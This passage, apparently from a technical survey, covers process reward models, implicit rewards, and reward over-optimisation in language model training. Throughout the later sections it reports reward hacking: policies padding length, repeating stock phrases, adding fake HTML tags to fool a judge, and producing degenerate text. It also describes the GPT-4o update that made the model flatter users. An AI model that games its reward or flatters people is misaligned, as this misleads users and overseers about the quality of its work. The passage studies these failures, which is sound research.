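| 3. $5x=2(3x-7)$ | Yes | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 4. $5x=6x-7$ | No | 0.10 | −0.85 |
| 5. $x=7$ | Follows from line 4 | 0 | −0.10 |

Line 1 scores 0.85 in the third column mainly because the problem is easy. An equally good first line on a very hard problem might score 0.05. The change removes this effect of difficulty because it is the chance after the step minus the chance before it, which is the step's advantage.

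The measures also give different results for detours. Writing down a true but useless identity is a correct step, but it doesn't raise the chance of success. A wrong guess may raise the chance if the model promptly checks and rejects it.

A PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels rewards a step for being correct, with some allowance for whether it is reasonable. *Math-Shepherd* rewards a step according to the chance of reaching the right answer from it or, with hard labels, whether the completer reached that answer at all. Yuan and colleagues reward the change in the chance of success from one step to the next. A model judge usually rewards steps it judges correct, though this depends on its instructions.

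The difference matters when training adds up the scores. The changes in the table sum to −0.80, which is the final outcome minus the starting chance of success, and splitting a line in two would not change that total. But a sum of correctness scores or success chances grows with the number of steps, so the policy can increase its reward by adding steps.

### Best-of-n selection in 2023

The best-known evidence for PRMs comes from using them to select among sampled solutions. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 into both an ORM and a PRM. A fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and each reward model picked the solution it scored highest. The PRM's score for a solution was the product of the probabilities that its steps were correct. The PRM's picks were right on 78.2% of the problems, more than the ORM's picks or the most common answer among the samples, and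 its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. Using the lowest step probability instead of the product made little difference, giving 77.6%.

The PRM also did better on 234 newer exam questions, scoring 72.9% against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. But the two reward models had learned from very different data, so the researchers ran a second comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, and training on step labels again gave better results. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues (2022) had found the two kinds of supervision about equal on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues think that study had too few step labels for the difference to show.

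Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so these results don't show whether training would teach it to exploit the PRM's errors. Even when the ORM was used only to select solutions, its flaws showed on the easiest problems, where accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions rose. The PRM's accuracy didn't fall on those problems, but selection keeps the output closer to the original model's than training does.

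### Putting step scores into the policy update

*Math-Shepherd* did test training. It compared PPO with a reward at the end of each step to PPO with a single ORM score at the end of the response. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Policy | Test | Before PPO | PPO with ORM | PPO with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
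| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

The PRM did better in all four cases, by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. However, it was compared with another learned model, even though the training problems had known answers that a program could have checked directly.

Results in the same paper suggest that the PRM became less useful as the policy improved. Before PPO, using the PRM to choose among 256 solutions from Mistral-7B gave 37.3% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for the most common answer. After PPO, the most common answer did better, with 42.3% compared with 41.1% for the PRM. The researchers attribute this to the initial reward model not being good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

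Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, adapted GRPO to step scores, using a PRM whose training data they built with the *Math-Shepherd* method. Let $r_{i,j}$ be the score of step $j$ in response $i$, let $e_{i,j}$ be the position of that step's last token, and let $R$ be the set of all step scores from all responses in the group. Then

$$\tilde r_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}, \qquad A_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\ e_{i,j}\,\ge\, t} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

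The advantage of token $t$ is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and every later one. Earlier steps drop out, because the token could not have affected them. Take a group of two responses with three steps each:

| Response and step | PRM score | Normalised score | Advantage of the step's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 2.03 |
| A, step 2 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.26 |
| A, step 3 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
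| B, step 1 | 0.9 | 0.77 | −2.03 |
| B, step 2 | 0.2 | −1.26 | −2.80 |
| B, step 3 | 0.1 | −1.55 | −1.55 |

The step where B goes wrong gets the largest penalty, which is better than giving all of B's tokens the same advantage. But B's first step has the same PRM score as A's and still gets −2.03 because of what came after it. Summing later scores makes sense when an early step can lead to a later failure, but in a single sample it also penalizes steps that had nothing to do with the failure, so the credit problem is only partly solved.

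The step-level version beat the whole-response version in the paper's own test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Summing step scores also carries the PRM's scoring errors back to earlier tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes an alternative, PURE, which uses the lowest step score instead.

### Implicit process rewards

Step labels are expensive, and a PRM needs new ones as the policy changes. Yuan and colleagues avoid them by changing the form of an ORM. In place of a scalar head, they use two language models, a trained one $\pi_\phi$ and a frozen reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and define the score of a response as

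$$r_\phi(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, not the policy, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before $y_t$. Training needs only outcome labels. It pushes $\sigma(r_\phi)$ towards 1 for correct responses and towards 0 for incorrect ones. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, and each term is one token's reward. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, a token twice as likely under $\pi_\phi$ as under the reference model gets a reward of about 0.035, and a token half as likely gets about −0.035.

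To justify reading these terms as process rewards, Yuan and colleagues add them up to token $t$ and prove that the partial sum satisfies

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

where the average runs over the ways the reference could finish the response from that point. The proof is short. The exponential turns the score back into a ratio of probabilities, and the part of the ratio that belongs to the unwritten tokens averages to 1 under the reference. So $q_t$ is a kind of average of the final score, weighted towards the best continuations. It lies between the plain average (approached as $\beta$ becomes very large) and the maximum (as $\beta$ approaches zero), which correspond to the soft and hard estimates. Each token's reward is then the change in $q_t$.

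However, the identity holds for any pair of language models, even if $\pi_\phi$ is untrained. It shows that the token rewards are consistent with the model's own final score, but that score may be wrong, and outcome labels constrain only the sum of the token rewards. Only experiments can show whether the negative rewards fall on the actual mistakes. In Yuan and colleagues' best-of-64 tests on MATH, which again measured selection among sampled solutions, implicit PRMs beat the team's reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

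Cui and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a method called PRIME. The policy, the implicit PRM and the reference all start as copies of one model, so every token reward is zero at first. In each training step, a program checks the final answers of the sampled responses or runs tests on their code. PRIME uses the results as labels to update the PRM on those same responses. Each token's advantage then combines the token rewards from that point on with the outcome reward for the whole response, each measured against the other responses to the prompt.

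"Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" compares PRIME with training on the outcome reward alone, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first fine-tuned on example solutions. After 240 steps, average test accuracy was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% without it. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 28% longer (680 seconds against 531), so PRIME needed about half the time. It was still ahead after 800 steps, and it also improved training with REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO.

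Updating the PRM during training seems to be essential. Cui and colleagues also trained a PRM in advance on 500,000 extra examples and then froze it. At first it was good at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, but it got steadily worse as the policy changed, while the PRMs that kept learning improved. An untrained copy of the starting model, updated throughout training, produced a better policy than the specially trained PRM did, perhaps because it learned only from the policy's own responses. They measured the PRMs' accuracy on whole responses, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the token rewards identify the faulty steps.

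## Over-optimisation: when a higher score means a worse answer

Over-optimisation is a pattern in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls as training or selection continues. Reward hacking is a behaviour in which the policy earns reward by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

In an example from Gao and colleagues, the gold score fell although no model had learned to exploit anything. They asked a language model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small reward model to pick the best of $n$ answers.

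| $n$ | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between 10 and 100 answers, the proxy score rose steeply and the gold score turned negative. The language model's parameters never changed, but a larger pool of answers was more likely to contain one that the reward model overrated. Gold scores on a single question fluctuate, as the last two rows show, but their average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls.

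Reward hacking also occurs without over-optimisation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat-racing game in which the trained boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. If the gold reward is for finishing the race, training didn't lower it, since an untrained boat presumably doesn't finish either. A coding model that games one task in twenty but legitimately solves more of the others than before is also hacking its reward, even though its gold reward is rising.

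### When a proxy is safe to raise

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when raising a proxy can never do harm. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. In their definition, the proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{gold}}(\pi) > J_{\text{gold}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward. An unhackable proxy may give two policies the same score when their gold rewards differ, but it never reverses their order.

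One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen can't be hacked, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the gold reward. A proxy that gives points only for the attic can be hacked, because the attic alone scores higher than the other two rooms together, though it is worth less to the owner.

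Even the two-room proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the gold reward. If the robot stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 on both, so the proxy rises while the gold reward falls by more than half.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general case. If a set of policies contains even a small region in which all the action probabilities can vary freely, a proxy is unhackable on that set only if it ranks every policy exactly as the gold reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because those sets contain such regions too.

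A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so the proxy and the gold reward are like two tilted planes above the same floor, where each point on the floor is a policy. Unless the planes tilt in exactly the same direction, some change to the policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Text generation with a length limit fits this if the state is all the text so far. But a neural network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only a small part of the space of possible policies, and that part need not contain a region where every probability can vary freely. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the policies that one network can reach. For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved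 that there are always useful unhackable proxies that don't just copy the gold reward's ranking.

The definition is also very strict, as the paper acknowledges. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy with a low proxy score would do very well on the true reward, even if training would never find that policy. And a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. The paper cites experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand for several environments and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings.

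Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the condition too restrictive and argue for a threshold instead. They start from a proxy that correlates with the gold reward on the reference policy's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives their definition in symbols: the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less gold reward than the reference policy. Over-optimisation can occur without meeting this definition, because the gold reward may fall from its peak but still end above its starting point.

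### How far the gold reward rises before it falls

Developers can't work out from these definitions when to stop training. To study that question, Gao and colleagues used their artificial gold model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, to score 100,000 pairs of responses. They marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ or by PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

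Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. These formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several shapes, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning is probably wrong very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

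The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log d = \frac{a}{b} - 1$$

At that point $a - b\log d$ equals $b$, so the peak score is simply $b\,d$. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the curve looks like this:

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 (peak) |
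| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |

The curve is quite flat near the top and declines slowly, so stopping a little late does little harm. But the position of the peak is very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from a divergence of 106 to about 403 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$, which changes much less with $b$.

In reinforcement learning, $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew while $a$ barely changed, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

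More training data for the reward model also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times gave no improvement, but training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially, so these models needed more varied data rather than more training steps.

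Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so they might have missed a trend that appears in much larger policies.

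Reinforcement learning is hard to compare with best-of-$n$ on that scale because its divergence is much larger. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers add a KL penalty partly to prevent this kind of decline. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of various strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so it affected the gold score much as stopping the run early would.

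At the same divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but no measurable gain in gold score. A developer watching only the proxy would have thought the penalty was helping. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. They also point out that PPO's own limit on each update slows the policy's drift and seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they couldn't explain why.

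Early stopping is still useful if someone knows when to stop, but the proxy score doesn't reveal when, because it keeps rising after answer quality has peaked.

### Selecting for noise

Gao and colleagues use a classification of Goodhart effects that Manheim and Garrabrant published in 2018 to explain the curves. The mildest effect is regressional Goodhart, or selecting for noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error unrelated to quality. A response with a very high proxy score is then probably good, but the error has probably also raised its score, just as the student with the top mark in an exam is usually both able and lucky.

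If the gold scores $X$ and the errors $Z$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected share of the proxy gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When signal and noise have equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 1 point above average in true quality, and the other point is noise. When the noise variance is three times the signal variance, only a quarter of the gain is real on average.

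Noise of this kind makes the proxy overestimate the gold score, but it can't make the gold score fall. Because the share is a fixed positive number, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, however strong the selection. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, so their experiments must have violated at least one of the assumptions.

Selecting for a higher proxy score can lower average quality if the proxy's error is larger for some responses than for others, even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case in which true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score equals true quality except for responses with quality between −1 and 1, where it adds an error with a standard deviation of 2. Responses with a proxy score above 1 have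 an average quality of about 0.74. For those scoring above 3, the average is only about 0.34, because outstanding responses are rare and most responses that score this high are middling ones with a large positive error.

### Failure outside the training data

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Suppose the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons. The reward model may then learn to score longer answers higher without limit. At ordinary lengths, both scores rise as the policy writes more. Past some length, further text makes the answer worse, but the reward model was not trained on answers that long and keeps raising the score.

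Random errors slow the policy's progress, but a wrong extrapolation like this rewards the policy for moving in the wrong direction, and more training takes it further. Gao and colleagues interpret $b$ as mainly a measure of this failure, and its decline in larger reward models as a sign that those models are more robust. They attribute part of the early gap between the slopes of the proxy and gold scores to noise selection. These interpretations are plausible, but the experiments didn't separate the two causes.

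Length can also mislead when no answers are extreme. If informative answers tend to be long, length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, and in these experiments it would look much like noise. They use "adversarial Goodhart" only for a system that deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might not hold for models capable of it.

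### Heavy-tailed errors

The argument about noise also assumed that enormous errors are extremely rare. Kwa and colleagues examined heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as with stock-market returns or the sizes of cities. A KL penalty gives very little protection against such errors.

Suppose that one response in a million gets a proxy score of 1,000 because of a glitch, and that ordinary responses score around 0. A policy that produces the glitch 1% of the time raises its average proxy score by 10. Its divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08, because the other 99% of its responses are unchanged. If another glitch scores a million points but occurs once in a trillion responses, the policy can gain the same 10 points by producing it once in 100,000 responses, with a divergence of about 0.00015. Kwa and colleagues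 proved that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence, while their true quality is no better than the starting policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Heavy-tailed errors are also an exception to the rule that independent noise can't make the gold score fall. With such errors, an extremely high proxy score most likely comes from a huge error, which is no evidence of quality. Moderate selection may raise the average quality of the chosen responses, but ever stricter selection brings it back to its starting level, though no lower. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, their theory implies that loosening the penalty can keep raising true quality.

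Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed errors. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normal. The results for random strings of tokens were less clear for the larger reward model. They also searched for strings that this model would score too highly, and the highest-scoring one they found received about 2.2, against an average of 0.3. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points on average, at a divergence of about 13. So the catastrophic case doesn't seem to describe these two models, though no search can cover every possible string.

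Kwa and colleagues think the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments occurred because the reward models' errors depend on quality, so that the responses the proxy overrates most tend to be bad. They add that a stronger search might still find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of training on learned rewards. Bounding the reward removes the heavy-tailed problem, but can distort the reward when rare large gains and losses matter, as in trading.

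### Direct preference methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its relatives train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They score responses with the log-ratio that served as an implicit process reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, not a reward model. DPO fits this score to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, which changes the policy directly. The policy samples nothing during training, so it would seem to have no scorer to exploit.

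Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall anyway. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different losses, each at seven settings of $\beta$. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Runs that allowed a large divergence often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

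Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well. The hump seems robust, but its exact formula is less certain.

The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest over-optimised much less. This can be reconciled with the finding that policy size hardly matters, because in DPO the policy also acts as the reward model, and larger reward models did help in the earlier experiments. A variant called IPO, whose loss aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of always pushing them further apart, kept the divergence lower and over-optimised less.

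Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons determine about the policy. If a prompt has three possible responses and two raters disagree about the first two, the loss is lowest when the policy's score is the same for both. If the reference gives those two equal probability, a policy that writes each of them half the time achieves the lowest loss, but so does one that writes each of them 1% of the time and the third response, which no rater has seen, 98% of the time. In a small artificial example, all three methods did shift probability to sequences missing from the data.

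### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no simple formula for its effect. The latest attempt to find one is *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026), which treats optimisation as picking the best response from a list. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ responses is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ better than average when $m$ is large.

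A divergence budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ responses, which limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data set another limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and in this model they carry no information about any others. Together,

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Because $\sqrt{K}$ is the same as $d$, the bound fits the nearly straight early climb in Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ curves. It also implies that the useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, moving the policy further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

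To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score each could reach by picking among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. For the two larger proxies, $\log M$ fitted significantly worse than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels had no noise. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

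If the trend continues, more data brings sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. But each larger dataset also added new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment can't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

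The theory limits how much the gold score can rise, but it doesn't explain why the score falls. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the data, so the expected gold gain always equals the proxy gain. Real reward models are worse estimates. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies. They tested only best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of existing responses that imitates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, so their formula remains untested for PPO or GRPO.

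### What a synthetic gold model leaves out

A gold model can score millions of responses, but the experiment then measures how well responses match another network's scores rather than what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. In ordinary training, some of the error arises before any reward model exists, because people sometimes choose a response that only looks right. In one early experiment, raters watching a video rewarded a robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was not holding it. A synthetic gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the measurements leave out this source of over-optimisation.

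The gold model's labels were also completely consistent, whereas InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on less than three quarters of comparisons. The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may make some of the same mistakes. A proxy that shares the gold model's mistakes looks more accurate than it would if humans judged it, so over-optimisation could begin earlier with human raters than the curves suggest.

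The gold score is the study's own standard for a good answer, but on the riddle about holes and water it was higher for a wrong answer than for the correct one. The correct answer, "a sponge", scored 0.48, while the pothole, picked from 30,000 candidates, scored 0.55.

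## How models exploit preference reward models, and what reduces it

A preference reward model tends to overvalue features that were common in the responses people preferred. Suppose it gives an extra 0.1 points to replies that open with "Okay". If a GRPO group contains 16 equally good replies and half of them open that way, those eight get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1, because GRPO divides each reward's distance from the mean (0.05) by the standard deviation (also 0.05). Without the division, the advantages are only 0.05 and −0.05, but they still favor "Okay" in batch after batch. The policy can learn this without information about the reward model, because it produces the feature by chance in some responses and training makes those responses more common.

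### Length

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports that a reward model used to train language models to summarise Reddit posts overvalued length. The researchers asked people to improve summaries with small edits. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited versions 82.8% of the time, almost as often as human raters did (84.1%). But when the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the raters.

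The policies learned to write longer summaries, which was partly an improvement because a longer summary can cover more of the post. After adjusting for length, the rate at which people preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones dropped by about 5%, but the largest policy still won about 65% of comparisons. Gao and colleagues saw a clearer failure in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

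### Stock phrases and formatting

A reward model usually scores each reply on its own, so it can't penalize a phrase for recurring across replies. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories. The counselling reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences. On unseen conversations, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training on stories, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

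The habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The prompts in the story task came from a Reddit forum, and the share of reasoning traces that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%. The reasoning comes before the response and influences it, so training on the response changes the reasoning too.

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether the reward model would penalise repetition if it scored each reply with the earlier ones as context. The policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model's score still rose while an outside measure of quality fell, and some of the same patterns returned, such as asking several questions at once. Scoring replies in isolation is therefore only part of the problem.

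Formatting can mislead a judge even when the judge's instructions contain the correct answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. Its grades rose sharply, but its accuracy on test problems peaked early. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy did worse, with its accuracy falling from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after.

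### Degenerate text

Enough optimisation against a reward model can degrade the text itself. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. People, rather than a synthetic gold model, compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

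In one post, a 28-year-old asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. At a divergence of 9, the policy summarised this in ordinary English. At about 250, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended in swearing. The reward model was trained on comparisons of ordinary summaries, which gave it little basis for scoring such text low. Raters had valued summaries that covered more of the post, so cramming in details may also have raised the score.

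Scores from fixed formulas can fail this way too. Stiennon and colleagues also picked the best of $n$ summaries by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. As $n$ grew, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

### DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness score

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, graphs a training run with the helpfulness reward model. Over about 700 steps, the reward trends up while the policy's pass rate on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, trends down. The pass-rate axis runs from 28% to 36%, so the fall is at most about 8 percentage points.

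DeepSeek's developers attribute the fall to the policy learning to exploit biases or inaccuracies in the reward model. The graph is consistent with that, but it doesn't show which features the policy exploited or whether its everyday answers also became less helpful. It also doesn't include a comparison run without the helpfulness reward. A helpfulness model isn't meant to judge programming contests, so the policy might have lost some coding ability simply because it was training on something else.

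### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

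The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users don't see the responses sampled in training, so this reward presumably came from a model that predicted their ratings. People sometimes give a reply a thumbs-up because it agrees with them, so agreement earns reward even when the user is wrong. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

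Adding a new reward can change which response scores highest, even if the old reward stays the same. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 30% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.68 to 0.62, but at 45% it loses by the same margin. OpenAI didn't disclose how it weighted the rewards, but it believes the update's changes together weakened a main reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check".

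OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. OpenAI's account includes no training run without the new reward, so the reward's share of the effect remains unclear.

### Stopping early against an independent measure

The simplest defence is to save the policy at regular intervals, test each saved version with a measure that training doesn't optimise, and keep the best one. This would have prevented two declines that Baldo and colleagues measured. Trained with the reward model alone, their counselling policy peaked at 3.69 on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, and ended at 3.37. The story policy peaked at 58.9 on a creative-writing benchmark and ended at 54.8.

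When many versions are compared on a noisy measure, the best score is partly luck, so the chosen version needs a second test on fresh prompts. The measure also has to be independent of the reward. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI compared it with the existing model on a small number of users, and its usual metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward was based on the same kind of feedback, so a policy that had learned to please users would score well on both.

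### Retraining on the policy's fresh samples

Early stopping limits how far training can go, whereas retraining the reward model on new comparisons may allow it to continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula for the gold score, $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$, to predict how much this would help. Suppose that developers cover a total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, and collect new comparisons and train a new reward model before each round. Each round covers a distance of $d/k$, so the final score is

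$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

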